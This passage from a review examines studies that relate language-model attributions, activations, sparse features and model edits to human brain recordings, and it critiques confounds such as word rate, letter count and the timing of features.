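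Some of the controls also contain real information about language, so they can absorb genuine linguistic effects, as Jia acknowledges. If scrambling the words leaves most of their meanings intact, a model that fails to beat scrambled text may still match the brain in how it represents those meanings. Of the 146 final comparisons, 134 came from the magnetic recordings, and the largest model had only about 1.7 billion parameters. Jia therefore treats the result as a limit on what these models and recordings can support, and leaves open whether larger models or better recordings would change it.

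## Studies that compare attributions with brain recordings

Researchers have combined attribution scores with brain recordings in two ways. In one design, they score how much each word contributed to the model's prediction of the next word, then use those scores to predict a listener's brain activity. For example, the score for how much "key" contributed to the prediction of "pocket" becomes one of the inputs to the regression. In the other design, they predict brain activity from the model's activations, then score how much each word contributed to that prediction. "Key" scores highly here if it affected the predicted brain activity, whether or not it helped the model predict "pocket".

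### Early studies of saliency and attention

*Explaining neural activity in human listeners with deep learning* (Russo, Ciarlo and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt to predict brain activity from attribution scores. The researchers reanalysed fMRI recordings of 27 Italians who had heard a 12-minute story played forwards and backwards. An Italian version of GPT-2 predicted each token from the preceding 15 to 90 seconds of text, and gradient × input scored every token in that stretch. The researchers looked for brain regions whose activity followed the scores more closely during forward speech than during backward speech. Backward speech is acoustically similar but has no meaning, so the comparison should remove purely acoustic effects.

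Of 1,000 regions, 17 passed this test with at least one of the three longest stretches of text (60, 75 and 90 seconds). None passed with the shorter stretches. With surprisal, a simpler measure that is higher for words to which the model gave a lower probability, 144 regions passed.

Russo and colleagues inferred that the brain and the model use a similar "weighing mechanism" for earlier words, and suggested that it matters only over long stretches of a story. But 12 of the 17 regions passed with only one length of text. The listeners' brain activity was the same in every analysis, so a mechanism in the listener should not appear with 60 seconds of text and vanish with 75. The comparison with backward speech also does not control for things that matter only to someone who understands the story, such as the start of a new scene. Russo and colleagues also warn against treating GPT-2 as a general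 model of cognition.

Lamarre, Chen and Deniz (2022), in *Attention weights accurately predict language representations in the brain*, used attention weights instead of attribution scores. They analysed brain recordings of six people reading English stories, and their regression controlled for low-level sensory features. In much of the frontal and temporal cortex, attention weights from BERT and GPT-2 predicted activity better than static word vectors did. In some places they also predicted it better than the models' activations did, and Lamarre and colleagues suggest that these areas may combine the meanings of neighbouring words. But attention also depends on a word's position, as attention sinks show, so position could explain part of the match.

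Kumar, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Shared functional specialization in transformer-based language models and the human brain*, used the outputs of BERT's attention heads to predict the brain activity of 63 people listening to stories. Each of BERT's 12 layers has 12 attention heads, which work in parallel and mix information from other words in different ways. The researchers controlled for word rate, speech sounds and silences. The heads' combined outputs predicted brain activity about as well as the model's activations did.

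Heads that drew on more distant words were more useful for predicting activity in prefrontal and left anterior temporal regions. Across the 144 heads, a head's average distance correlated at 0.65 with one of the two main dimensions along which the heads' usefulness varied across the brain. When Kumar and colleagues shuffled the outputs among the heads of each layer, the highest such correlation on any dimension fell to 0.26. In a separate analysis, heads that carried information about grammar tended to predict activity in certain brain regions, but this tendency disappeared in an untrained BERT.

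These controls make it unlikely that the patterns come from the network's design alone. The patterns could still reflect a match in timing, because heads that draw on distant words may produce slowly changing outputs, and some brain regions also respond to language over longer periods. Kumar and colleagues caution that predicting brain activity well doesn't make the heads' outputs a mechanistic model of the brain.

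### Predicting the brain from ten scores per word

Rahimi and colleagues ran the most extensive test of attribution scores as predictors of brain recordings, using 150 recordings of 147 people listening to stories of about 7 to 15 minutes. The researchers scored the words in ten-word windows with four methods (gradient norm, gradient × input, integrated gradients and erasure) and three models (GPT-2, Phi-2 and Llama 2).

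Gradient norm and gradient × input predicted brain activity better than integrated gradients and erasure did. Their scores were highest in and around the auditory cortex, at about 60 per cent of the noise ceiling, and lower in regions that handle later stages of language processing.

This order doesn't reflect the methods' merits as explanations. Of the four, only integrated gradients satisfies completeness, and only erasure measures what happens when a word is missing. The comparisons also weren't quite equivalent, because erasure explained the next word's probability while the other methods explained its logit.

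Word rate is an obvious rival explanation for a high score in the auditory cortex. The norms that Rahimi and colleagues used are never negative, so their sum tends to grow with the number of words in a scan. To test this, the researchers built a baseline of 130 features: the energy in 128 bands of sound frequency, the loudness, and the word rate. They then measured

unique variance = R² (baseline and attributions together) − R² (baseline alone)

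The attributions added a significant amount in the auditory cortex and several higher regions. This is the study's best evidence that the match is more than a response to sound and speed.

The baseline did not include word frequency, word length, part of speech or position in the story. Part of speech could matter because the attribution scores vary with it. Interjections scored highest on average and prepositions lowest, with nouns and adjectives spread widely in between, so the ten scores give the regression some information about which kinds of word fell in each scan. Listeners' brains may also respond differently to nouns and prepositions, even if they don't weigh earlier words as the model does. If so, the unique variance could come from a stimulus confound missing from the baseline. Adding these properties to the baseline would show how much of the unique variance remains.

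Rahimi and colleagues also found that the attributions predicted brain activity better than the models' activations did in the auditory cortex, but worse in the inferior frontal gyrus and the angular gyrus, two regions that help people combine meanings. If the attributions reflected a way of using context that the models share with people, they should do well in regions like these.

The comparison was uneven. Each word had only ten attribution scores but 768 activations, so the researchers repeated the test with the activations reduced to 20 dimensions. The activations then did slightly worse, and the attributions outperformed them in four of nine regions. The activations could also draw on at least 1,024 tokens of context, while the attributions covered ten words. The activations came from one layer per model, chosen based on earlier studies rather than for its fit to each region.

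Rahimi and colleagues suggest that auditory regions suit attributions because attributions measure sensitivity to local changes in the text, while activations summarise information from a longer stretch. This is their interpretation, and they did not test it. A confound in the speech would also have its strongest effect in the auditory cortex.

### How the last layer becomes a word count

When Rahimi and colleagues used conductance to score each layer separately, the last layer's scores were little more than a word count.

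Because almost all the conductance goes to the most recent word in the window, the ten scores for "key", one for each position, approach (0, …, 0, 1). So do the scores of every other word. If "put the key" falls within one scan, the researchers add the three sets of scores:

(0, …, 0, 1) + (0, …, 0, 1) + (0, …, 0, 1) = (0, …, 0, 3)

Nine of the ten features are almost always zero, and the tenth is the number of words in the scan, so a scan with five words gives (0, …, 0, 5). The regression also includes the five previous scans, so it receives six successive word counts, much as it would from an ordinary control for word rate.

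Averaging over the ten positions confirms this. In the last layer, the average is about 0.1 for every part of speech, as expected if one position scores 1 and the other nine score 0. In the early layers, the averages differ between parts of speech.

The last layer's scores were the best predictors for a large share of the voxels in every region the researchers examined. A quirk of the model has confounded these scores with the pace of speech. The scores can be faithful, because GPT-2 reads its prediction from the final position, and they can predict brain activity, because the brain responds to the pace of speech. Neither fact depends on what the words mean, so the last layer of a GPT-2 with random weights should predict the same voxels about as well.

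### Layers that matter to the model and to the brain

Rahimi and colleagues also tested whether a model's most important layers are the ones that best predict brain activity. They measured a layer's importance by the share of words for which it had the highest conductance, and its fit to the brain by the share of voxels that it predicted best. Across layers, the two measures correlated at 0.87 in GPT-2, 0.84 in Phi-2 and 0.91 in Llama 2.

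Both measures were high in the early and late layers and low in between, and two curves with that shape will correlate strongly even if their peaks have different causes. When the researchers left out the first three and last three layers, the correlation fell to 0.45 in Phi-2 and 0.57 in Llama 2.

Leaving out only the last layer made little difference in Llama 2, where the correlation was 0.92. Word rate could still be a cause, because the scores concentrate steadily more on the most recent word in deeper layers. The layers just before the last therefore also partly reflect the word count.

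The early peak is a better candidate for a meaningful match, because early layers distinguish between kinds of word. If this is why they predict the auditory cortex, the layers that best predict each region should show a consistent trend in this sensitivity from auditory to higher regions. Instead, it fell in GPT-2, showed no clear direction in Llama 2 and rose in Phi-2. A computation that models and brains share should not depend so much on the choice of model, so Rahimi and colleagues limit this explanation to GPT-2.

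### Information from words the listener has not heard

The timing Rahimi and colleagues assign to the scores creates another difficulty. When "Anna" is the first word in the window, its score describes how much it contributed to the prediction of "pocket", ten words later. But they attach this score to the moment the listener hears "Anna". At the pace of "Pieman", that is more than four seconds before the listener hears "pocket".

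The regression uses features from up to 7.5 seconds before each scan, so it can use the features for "Anna" to predict a scan that already includes part of the response to "pocket". Since those features also depend on "pocket", they may predict the scan because they contain information about the later word. This confound in the design of the features would look like evidence that the listener gave "Anna" a particular weight.

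Rahimi and colleagues acknowledge the problem and leave open whether the extra information is a confound or a useful way to study how the brain anticipates words. Russo and colleagues instead attached to each word the scores of the words before it, so "pocket" would carry the scores for "Anna", "key" and the other words before it. Doing the same with the larger set of recordings would show how much of the match depends on later words.

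### Brain scores as a test of explanations

Rahimi and colleagues have changed their conclusions since the April 2025 version of their paper. In that version, they reported that early layers matched early stages of language processing in the brain and later layers matched more advanced ones. They called the two successful gradient methods the most "biologically plausible" and proposed using the match with the brain to assess explanation methods.

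The current version attributes much of the late layers' success to word rate. It also treats the match with brain recordings as evidence about an explanation method only alongside an independent analysis of what the scores contain. Without that analysis, anyone judging the last layer's scores by how well they predicted brain recordings would have concluded that they captured something important about language.

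Nobody has shown that attribution methods with higher brain scores are more faithful. Rahimi and colleagues leave this to future work. A proper test would measure the brain scores and faithfulness of many methods, using the same models and stories. Four methods are too few, because two unrelated rankings of four items match exactly by chance one time in 24.

### Explaining a prediction of brain activity

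Proietti and colleagues, who presented their work at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, asked which words a model needs in order to predict brain activity. Their main recordings came from eight people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter*, and they repeated the main analyses with nine people reading stories from a radio programme, *The Moth Radio Hour*. Their method has five steps:

1. For each word, give the model that word and the 639 before it, and take one layer's activations at the last word.
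2. Average the activations of the words within each scan, put four scans side by side, and fit a ridge regression that predicts every voxel.
3. Freeze the regression and attach it to the model as an extra layer, so that gradients can run from the predicted brain activity back to the input words.
4. Measure the error of the prediction, error = (1/V) · Σ (recorded activity − predicted activity)², where V is the number of voxels.
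5. Use integrated gradients to divide this error among the words.

They then scored the same words for their contribution to the model's prediction of the next word, and compared the two sets of scores.

Word rate is much less of a problem here, because the *Harry Potter* readers always saw four words per scan and step 2 takes an average. But the error in step 4 includes noise from the recording, so a word's score for a single scan depends partly on chance. Patterns across thousands of words are more reliable than any one word's score.

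Step 4 also involves an approximation. Proietti and colleagues describe splitting the regression into four parts, one per scan, and comparing each part's prediction with the full recording. Suppose the recorded activity is 0.4 and each part predicts 0.1. Together the parts predict the activity perfectly, but each one alone has an error of 0.3. The scores therefore don't exactly explain the whole regression's prediction. The main results held when the researchers used a regression with only one scan, where this problem doesn't arise.

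### Different words for different predictions

To compare the two sets of scores, Proietti and colleagues took the smallest group of words that held a given share of the total score, and calculated

overlap = number of words in both groups ÷ number of words in either group

If each group has ten words and they have two in common, the overlap is 2/18, or 0.11. For the words that made up the top 10 per cent of the score or less, the overlap was about 0.1 to 0.2. This was more than chance would produce, but most of the top words for predicting the brain recordings were not the top words for predicting the next word. The result also held for the *Moth* stories and for two other attribution methods.

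This matters for any study that uses next-word scores as evidence about the brain. A high score for "key" in the prediction of "pocket" is weak evidence that "key" helps the model match a reader's brain activity. The scores that Rahimi and colleagues used may still predict brain activity, but they don't identify which words make the model's activations match it.

Proietti and colleagues also compared the kinds of word that mattered, using labels for grammar, meaning and story elements such as characters and actions. Next-word prediction gave more weight to grammatical information, while brain prediction gave more to meaning and story elements. The top words, which together held 60 per cent of the score, covered about 28 per cent of the meaning labels for brain prediction, compared with 13 per cent for next-word prediction.

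Part of this gap arises because brain prediction spread its score over more words in the middle and late layers, and a larger group of words covers more labels of every kind. But size can't explain why next-word prediction favoured grammar, so the groups also differ in kind. The finding fits the evidence that word meanings account for much of the match between activations and the brain. It could arise if the model and the brain share information about meaning, even if they process the words differently.

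Proietti and colleagues found similar patterns in transformers, in Mamba, and in a model that combines the two designs. Mamba has no attention and instead carries a running summary of the text, so a quirk of attention alone is unlikely to explain the patterns.

The results for position are less secure. With integrated gradients, next-word prediction had sharp peaks at both ends of the context, while brain prediction had a broad peak over recent words and a weaker one at the start. The researchers suggest that the brain may use early context more flexibly. But the regression uses the activations at all 16 words in the last four scans, which would by itself broaden the recent peak. The peak stayed broad when they used only one scan, though the regression still used activations at four words. With SmoothGrad, the early peak became larger for brain prediction than for next-word prediction in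 three of the models. Because this comparison reverses with the attribution method, it can't support a claim about the brain's flexibility.

### Replacing the top words

Proietti and colleagues checked the scores by replacing the top-scoring words with random words from the same chapter or random words of the same part of speech, and compared this with replacing randomly chosen words. The check supported the scores for next-word prediction. Replacing the top words made the predictions much worse, while replacing random words had little effect.

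Replacing random words also greatly harmed brain prediction. Replacing the top-scoring words did as much harm or more, but the difference was far less clear than for next-word prediction. Proietti and colleagues argue that predicting the brain depends on context spread over many words, so any disruption is harmful. But the result is equally consistent with scores that only roughly identify the important words. The check therefore supports the scores for next-word prediction better than those for brain prediction.

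Attributions for brain prediction also changed more with context length than those for next-word prediction, which raises a similar doubt. The researchers repeated the analysis on two models with 80 words of context instead of 640 and compared the scores of the words that appeared in both. For next-word prediction, the two rankings had a correlation of about 0.8 and the top words overlapped by more than 0.5. For brain prediction, the correlation was about 0.44, and the overlap stayed below 0.1 until the groups of top words accounted for at least 80 per cent of the score.

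Only the model's input and the regression fitted to it had changed, while the chapter people read and their brain recordings were the same. The scores should not have changed so much if they revealed which words the readers' brains used.

### An oscillation in one model

Llama 3.2-1B had the highest brain score of the five main models and the strangest attributions. On the *Harry Potter* chapter, the importance of words peaked and dipped repeatedly with distance from the latest word, rather than being concentrated in one part of the context. The peaks for brain prediction were at the same distances as the troughs for next-word prediction.

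The pattern appeared in the results for all eight readers, but this doesn't show that it came from the brain. All eight analyses used the same model and text, so a pattern from either one would also appear in every reader's results.

Several checks suggest that the oscillation does not come from the brain. It appeared with integrated gradients and gradient × input but disappeared with SmoothGrad. It also disappeared when the researchers shortened the context to 80 words or used the *Moth* stories, and it was absent from Qwen2-1.5B, a model with a very similar design. Proietti and colleagues conclude that the text and the model's context interacted, and that the gradients amplified the effect.

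That makes the oscillation partly an artefact of the method, although SmoothGrad could also have averaged away a real but delicate feature of the model. Replacing words at the peaks and troughs would help settle this. If the peak words affected the prediction more, the oscillation would be a quirk of the model that gradients had correctly detected. Neither result would show that people read this way.

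### Why these scores do not describe the brain directly

Proietti and colleagues' method computes gradients from the predicted brain activity back through the regression and the language model to the words. The gradients do not pass through the brain itself, because the method uses the recording only as fixed numbers, first to fit the regression and then to measure its error.

The regression uses whatever information in the model's activations predicts the voxel, and the attribution method traces that information back to the words the model got it from. A word can therefore score highly for reasons unrelated to how the reader used it. Suppose a brain region responds to the idea of a container when the reader reaches "pocket". The model might already represent that idea after "put the key in", and the regression would learn to use it. The attribution method would then assign high scores to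 "put" and "key", even if the reader's response came entirely from "pocket".

The scores still help explain why a model predicts brain recordings. For instance, they could reveal a confound if most of the credit went to punctuation or the first word of each sentence. Researchers can also use them to choose which words to change in an experiment with people.

The models in these studies are small or old by current standards. Rahimi and colleagues used models released between 2019 and 2023. Proietti and colleagues worked mainly with models of one to two billion parameters, and their largest had seven billion. One reason is the computing time that attributions require. Proietti and colleagues needed more than 4,300 hours on a single graphics processor to compute theirs, and Rahimi and colleagues kept their windows to ten words to limit computation. Whether the patterns hold in today's largest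 models is unknown.

### From words to features

Some newer studies use sparse autoencoders to find the individual features of a model that predict brain activity, instead of scoring words. Xie and Al-Moubayed, for example, split GPT-2's activations into features this way. This method can show what kind of information produces the match between the model and brain activity, but not which words the model used.

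Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026), in *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, analysed high-resolution fMRI recordings of eight people who each heard 200 sentences three times. For each voxel, they selected a few of about 32,000 features of the two-billion-parameter model Gemma 2 and always added surprisal. An average of 18 features per voxel predicted activity almost as well as the model's 2,304 activations.

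Many of the selected features had recognisable meanings. For voxels that respond to abstract sentences, a feature for places and scenery lowered the predicted activity in 156 of 160 cases, and a feature for emotions and relationships usually raised it. The researchers also found a group of voxels that responded to sentences about people. In five of the eight participants, 80 per cent of the voxels with this pattern lay in a region that earlier research had linked to thinking about other people's minds, although the search had not used the voxels' locations.

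Surprisal alone was enough to predict activity in some voxels. In the middle frontal gyrus, part of the language network, adding features did not significantly improve the predictions, and the gain was also smallest there in two other datasets. This kind of match shows that the region responds more to sentences to which the model assigns low probability, but it doesn't support claims about how much weight the listener gave to a particular word.

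Two of the most common features turned out to track the number of tokens in a sentence, a much simpler property than meaning. They were active only on the first token, and Lepori and colleagues averaged each feature over all the tokens, so longer sentences had lower averages. For example, a feature with a value of 12 on the first token and 0 elsewhere averages 1.5 in a sentence of eight tokens and 1 in a sentence of twelve. All the sentences had the same number of words, so the token count reflected how many rare words the tokeniser had split. As with the last-layer conductance in the story-listening study, a quirk of the model and a step in the researchers' calculations had produced a stand-in for a simple property of the text. Here the researchers could identify it because they could inspect each feature.

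The autoencoder was also built to rank its features from most to least general. The first 128 features, 0.4 per cent of the total, contributed most to predicting activity in the language network. This suggests that the model and the brain share broad distinctions more than fine detail. The experiment may exaggerate this pattern, because each fMRI voxel covers many neurons and 200 sentences offer few chances to detect a narrow feature.

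Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, report that features labelled as semantic, used alone, achieved 94 per cent of the best prediction. GPT-4 supplied the labels, and human annotators changed 11 per cent of the semantic labels in a sample they checked. The semantic group also contained about 6,700 features, enough to carry much information about grammar and position. The result is therefore weak evidence that meaning alone produces the match between model and brain.

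The older practice of examining a model's activations one dimension at a time can itself create an artefact. *Back to the Feature* (2026) used electrode recordings of people listening to a story. Because each dimension mixed several kinds of information, the same dimensions seemed to matter in every brain region and at every moment. By contrast, different sets of sparse features predicted activity in the superior temporal gyrus and the inferior frontal gyrus, and before and after a word began.

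Lepori and colleagues, by contrast, found that features chosen for a voxel in one language region predicted voxels in other language regions almost as well as voxels in the same region (average scores of 0.50 and 0.51, respectively). The recordings may explain some of the contrast, since electrodes can separate moments that fMRI blurs together. Feature selection may also contribute. Both studies used lasso, a regression that tends to keep one of several correlated features and drop the rest, so two regions can end up with different features that carry much the same information. Testing whether one region's features also predict another region, as Lepori and colleagues did, is a better way to tell whether the regions differ.

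## Experiments that change the model or the text

The comparisons between attribution scores and brain recordings all use an already trained model and people who hear or read ordinary text. Many properties of ordinary text are correlated, so a match between model and brain can have very different explanations. For example, words with more letters usually have more sounds. If a language model's activations encode the number of letters and a brain region responds to the number of sounds, the activations will predict activity in that region even if the model and the region have nothing else in common.

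Researchers can separate letter-based and sound-based explanations by changing one property while keeping the other fixed. They can also compare words like "though", which has six letters and two sounds, with words like "taxi", which has four letters and five sounds. A brain region that tracks the number of sounds should respond more to words like "taxi", but a model that relies on letter count would predict a stronger response to words like "though". Researchers can also keep the text the same and remove the letter count from the model's activations. If the brain score falls, the match depended on the letter count or on something closely tied to it.

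Removing information from a model helps explain why it predicts brain recordings. Training a model to predict those recordings better or worse shows what else it gains or loses as its predictions change. Researchers need new text and new brain scans to support a claim about the listener.

### Why text models predict the auditory cortex

Language models trained only on text predict activity in the early auditory cortex, which processes sound. Oota, Çelik and colleagues (2023), in *Speech language models lack important brain-relevant semantics*, investigated why. They used fMRI recordings of six people who had both listened to and read the same 11 stories from *The Moth Radio Hour*. In the reading sessions, each word stayed on the screen for as long as the narrator had taken to say it. The researchers tested three text models (BERT, GPT-2 and FLAN-T5) and two speech models (Wav2Vec2.0 and Whisper).

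For each two-second scan, they counted the letters and words and measured how much the word lengths varied. They also measured many properties of the speech, from the number of phonemes (distinct sounds) to the energy in 448 frequency bands. To remove a property, they fitted a regression that predicted the model's activations from it, then subtracted the prediction:

remaining activations = original activations − (property × fitted weights)

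Suppose three scans cover 10, 14 and 18 letters, and one activation has the values 4, 9 and 8. The best-fitting straight line predicts 5, 7 and 9. Subtracting these predictions leaves −1, 2 and −1, which have no linear relationship with the letter count. The researchers then fitted encoding models to the original activations and to what remained after the subtraction, and compared the brain scores.

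Before any low-level properties of the text were removed, the text models predicted activity in the early auditory regions very well while people listened. Oota and colleagues attribute this match almost entirely to those properties, but their results for single properties are more modest. Removing the letter count lowered the models' scores in these regions by more than 30 per cent, and removing the word count lowered them by more than 25 per cent. These percentages can't simply be added, because scans with more words also have more letters.

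Toneva, one of the researchers, later wrote that the ability to predict the auditory cortex "immediately vanished" when the team disrupted the model's information about word length. The figures for single properties don't support such a strong claim about word length alone. The letter count for a scan depends partly on how many words the narrator says in two seconds, so removing it also removes information about the pace of speech.

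After the same procedure, though, text models kept most of their match with language regions in the frontal, temporal and parietal lobes, both when people read and when they listened. In one participant's reading data, removing the letter count from BERT lowered the scores by 80 to 100 per cent in early visual regions but by only 0 to 20 per cent in language regions, so the removal hadn't simply degraded the activations as a whole. Speech models, by contrast, still predicted early auditory regions after the researchers removed low-level properties, but their scores in the language regions fell to chance.

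This is probably the clearest case of a match without shared computation. A model that receives only text can't be processing sound as the auditory cortex does, and the match could instead come from the correlation between letters and phonemes. Researchers knew enough about the auditory cortex to be suspicious, but in a less familiar region they might have taken an equally high score as a discovery about how the brain processes language. The attribution scores that Rahimi and colleagues tested also did best around the auditory cortex, so it would be useful to add letter and phoneme counts to their controls.

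### What else disappears with a property

Removing one kind of information from a model can also remove other kinds. Oota and colleagues recorded which of 858 diphones, or pairs of neighbouring sounds, occurred during each scan. When they removed this information from BERT, its scores in language regions fell by 20 to 40 per cent, even though BERT has no access to sound. The researchers' explanation is that many common short words consist of one or two diphones. A list of diphones therefore partly identifies the words, so removing the diphone information also removes information about the words.

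Letter counts have a similar problem. Long words tend to be rarer than short ones, and function words such as "the" and "of" are short, so subtracting everything that varies with letter count also subtracts some information about word frequency and part of speech. If the brain score then falls, the useful information overlaps with the removed property, but other evidence is needed to show which part of the overlap the brain responds to.

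A match that remains after a property is removed is easier to interpret, because that property can't explain it, at least through a linear relationship. But the match may still come from properties that the researchers left in. For example, Oota and colleagues didn't remove position in the story, which Hadidi and colleagues found to account for much of the match in other recordings.

The method also removes only linear information. Oota and colleagues consider this sufficient because their encoding model is linear too, but the language model may still represent the property nonlinearly. The experiment therefore tests what a linear regression can recover from the activations, and doesn't show that the language model no longer represents word length.

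### Training a model to predict the brain badly

Another approach is to change the model's parameters. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) trained models to predict brain activity poorly while still predicting words well. They used BERT, GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter Llama model, with fMRI recordings of eight people reading *Harry Potter* and six people reading *Moth* stories.

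They attached a second output, called a brain head, that learned to predict activity in language regions from the model's last layer. Normally, training would also adjust the layers below to help the brain head. The researchers reversed the gradients at the point where the head joined the model, so training adjusted those layers to make its task harder. To preserve word prediction, they trained the model on both objectives at once:

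total loss = 0.1 × language-modelling loss + 10 × brain loss

The control models went through the same extra training, including the reversed gradients, but with the scans shuffled so that they no longer corresponded to the text. After training, the researchers fitted new regressions to measure brain scores on held-out text. They compared a misaligned model with its control only if the two predicted words about equally well and the misaligned model had a significantly lower brain score. For BERT and *Harry Potter*, six of the eight readers' recordings met these conditions.

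Merlin and Toneva then tested the models on more than 200 language datasets. In each test, they trained a small classifier on the model's activations to predict a linguistic property, such as whether a verb agrees with its subject or whether a sentence contains a negation. They repeated each test six times and counted one model as better only when the difference was significant.

Averaged over all combinations of models and recordings, the controls won significantly more often than the misaligned models, but results for individual combinations were less uniform. The table also compares the original models with "brain-tuned" models, which the researchers trained to predict brain activity better. "Yes" means a statistically significant overall advantage.

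| Model and recordings | Did the control beat the misaligned model? | Did the brain-tuned model beat the original? |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, *Harry Potter* | Yes | No clear overall gain |
| BERT, *Moth* | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-2, *Harry Potter* | Not quite (p = 0.055) | No clear overall gain |
| GPT-2, *Moth* | Inconsistent | Yes |
| Llama, *Harry Potter* | Yes | Yes |
| Llama, *Moth* | Yes | Yes |

With GPT-2 and the *Moth* recordings, the training significantly lowered the brain score for only three people, so the experiment had less chance of finding an effect. The controls did better on average in grammar, meaning, discourse, reasoning and word forms, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

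Merlin and Toneva's results support the conclusion that some of the information that predicts brain activity also helps with language tasks. This is narrower than their own inference that a model needs brain alignment to maintain its linguistic competence. Suppose a model's activations distinguish living things from objects, and this distinction predicts activity in a language region. Training the model to predict that region badly will weaken the distinction, and a classifier that identifies living subjects will then do worse. This would happen even if the model and the brain made the distinction by entirely different steps, because the training penalises information that the brain head can use, however the model produced it.

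The shuffled-scan control also leaves open the possibility that removing almost any rich, meaningful information would have harmed the misaligned models as much. Shuffled scans have no stable relationship with the text, so the reversed gradients had little specific information to remove from the control models. A stricter control would train a model against another target that its activations predict equally well, such as the activations of an unrelated language model. If performance fell by the same amount, the damage would have little to do with the brain in particular.

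The measurements also limit the conclusion. The researchers tested word prediction on held-out sections of the stories people had read, so the misaligned models could have become worse at predicting other kinds of text. A win rate counts how often one model beats another, so it doesn't measure the size of the difference.

### What brain recordings add

In 2025, Moussa, Klakow and Toneva brain-tuned speech models, whose match with the brain's language regions had seemed to come from low-level properties of speech. According to Merlin and Toneva, brain-tuning significantly improved the models' performance on tasks that involve meaning. Toneva writes in an essay, without giving figures, that brain-tuned models pick up features of speech beyond word length, and that their internal organisation resembles the brain's order of processing more closely than the original models' does.

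The brain-tuned text models of Merlin and Toneva beat the controls in all six combinations. But only the controls were trained with reversed gradients, so the two groups differed in more than whether the scans matched the text. The brain-tuned models also had a significant overall advantage over the original models in four of the six combinations. That comparison avoids the problem of reversed gradients, but the brain-tuned models had received extra training on the stories. Tuning another set of models towards shuffled scans, without reversing the gradients, would show how much of the gain comes from the brain data.

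If the gain is real, a simple explanation is that a recording contains traces of the distinctions a reader makes, which a model can use as extra training labels. The model could learn from them that two words are alike in some respect without learning how the reader's brain works this out.

### Choosing sentences to raise or lower brain activity

Researchers can test a model's predictions by giving people new text to read. In *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024) first recorded brain activity in five people as they read 1,000 varied sentences. They then fitted an encoding model that used activations from layer 22 of GPT2-XL to predict the average response of the language network, the set of left-hemisphere regions that respond strongly to language. On held-out sentences, the correlation between predicted and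 measured responses was 0.38, against a noise ceiling of 0.56. Every sentence had six words and stood alone, so the model couldn't succeed by tracking word count or position in a story.

They then used it to search about 1.8 million sentences for the 250 with the highest predicted responses and the 250 with the lowest. The "drive" sentences included "Turin loves me not, nor will" and the "suppress" sentences included "We were sitting on the couch." New participants read these 500 sentences in the scanner, along with some or all of the original 1,000.

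In another version, the researchers wrote sentences by starting with a random one and using gradients to choose changes that should raise or lower the predicted response. The table compares responses to these sentences with responses to the original, ordinary sentences.

| Test | New participants | Drive sentences | Suppress sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by search, shown in mixed order | 3 | 85.7% higher | 97.5% lower |
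| Found by search, shown in blocks of one type | 4 | 12.9% higher | 56.6% lower |
| Edited with gradients, shown in mixed order | 2 | 57% higher | No suppression |

The sentences found by search had effects in the predicted direction both times, but the size of the effects varied greatly with how the researchers presented the sentences. The edited sentences probably failed to suppress activity because many resembled lists of words, and the data used to fit the encoding model contained no such lists.

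The model also predicted differences between individual sentences. For the three people who read all 1,500 sentences in mixed order, predicted and recorded responses correlated at 0.43. Tuckute and colleagues estimated that variation between people would limit even a perfect model to 0.62. For the ordinary sentences alone, the correlation was 0.30 out of a possible 0.39, so the extreme sentences alone didn't produce the result.

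To find out what the language network was responding to, the researchers had several thousand people rate the sentences. Less probable sentences produced stronger responses, as did sentences that people thought they would rarely encounter. Sentences that were easy to picture produced weaker responses. Responses peaked at intermediate levels of grammaticality and plausibility, where a sentence is odd but still recognisable as language. Surprisal alone predicted the responses much less well than GPT2-XL's full activations.

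These results are strong evidence that GPT2-XL contains information about how strongly people's language regions respond, and that this information carries over to new people and unusual sentences. They don't show that the brain processes sentences as GPT2-XL does. The language network could simply work harder on odd sentences, and a transformer's activations could also be distinctive for those sentences. Tuckute and colleagues write that their approach requires similar representations but not similar implementation.

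### Turning an explanation into a story

A sentence chosen by an encoding model can activate a brain region without anyone knowing why. In *Generative causal testing to bridge data-driven models and scientific theories in language neuroscience*, Antonello, Singh and colleagues (2024) wanted to test explanations that a person could read, such as "this voxel responds to food preparation". They used activations from two large language models, LLaMA and OPT, to fit encoding models to about 20 hours of brain recordings from each of three people listening to stories.

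For each voxel, the researchers ranked phrases of one to three words by the response the LLaMA-based encoding model predicted. They gave GPT-4 a sample of the top phrases and asked it to propose themes. GPT-4 then wrote new phrases on each theme, and the researchers chose the theme whose phrases produced the highest predicted response as the voxel's explanation.

To test the explanations, the researchers chose 17 voxels per person and had GPT-4 write stories with one paragraph for each voxel's theme. The same three people returned to the scanner and read the stories at about the pace of conversation. If the explanation for a voxel was right, that voxel should have been more active during its own paragraph than during the others.

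This happened for 41 of the 51 voxels. The average increase was 0.198 standard deviations and was statistically significant in each participant. The researchers estimate that a perfect explanation would typically have produced an increase of 0.4 to 0.7. They also tested audio versions of five of the stories on one participant, which worked slightly less well than text but still had a significant effect.

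The success rate applies to a selected set of voxels, not the whole brain. From 500 well-predicted voxels per person, Antonello and colleagues took the 40 for which the LLaMA and OPT encoding models agreed most, and chose the final 17 from those. Voxels with more agreement also responded more strongly to their paragraphs. An explanation that depends on the choice of language model is therefore probably unreliable.

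Some voxels didn't respond, even though the researchers had checked that each paragraph fitted its theme and raised the encoding model's predicted response. For one participant's "surprise" voxel, the model predicted an increase of 1.38 standard deviations, but the recorded response fell by 0.14. For "hair and clothing", the predicted increase was 1.30, and the response fell by 0.10. These explanations described the encoding model well enough to control its output, but they were wrong about the brain. Antonello and colleagues conclude that most failures came from the encoding models, which can predict responses to natural stories well and still be inaccurate.

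The method did better with some larger regions. In one participant, all eight targeted regions responded to the paragraphs written for them, including a region known to respond to body parts. Three regions that respond to places were harder to tell apart, because a story written for one also activated the other two. The researchers therefore had GPT-4 write stories that included one kind of content and avoided another, such as place names without directions. These stories separated all three regions in one participant but only two in another, although Microsoft Research's *Understanding the brain with AI-driven explanations and experiments* describes the three as successfully separated.

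The researchers also looked for small specialised areas in the prefrontal cortex of two people. Of the candidate areas with stable explanations, 47 of 73 responded as predicted in one person but only 21 of 128 in the other. The themes included dialogue, clock times and measurements.

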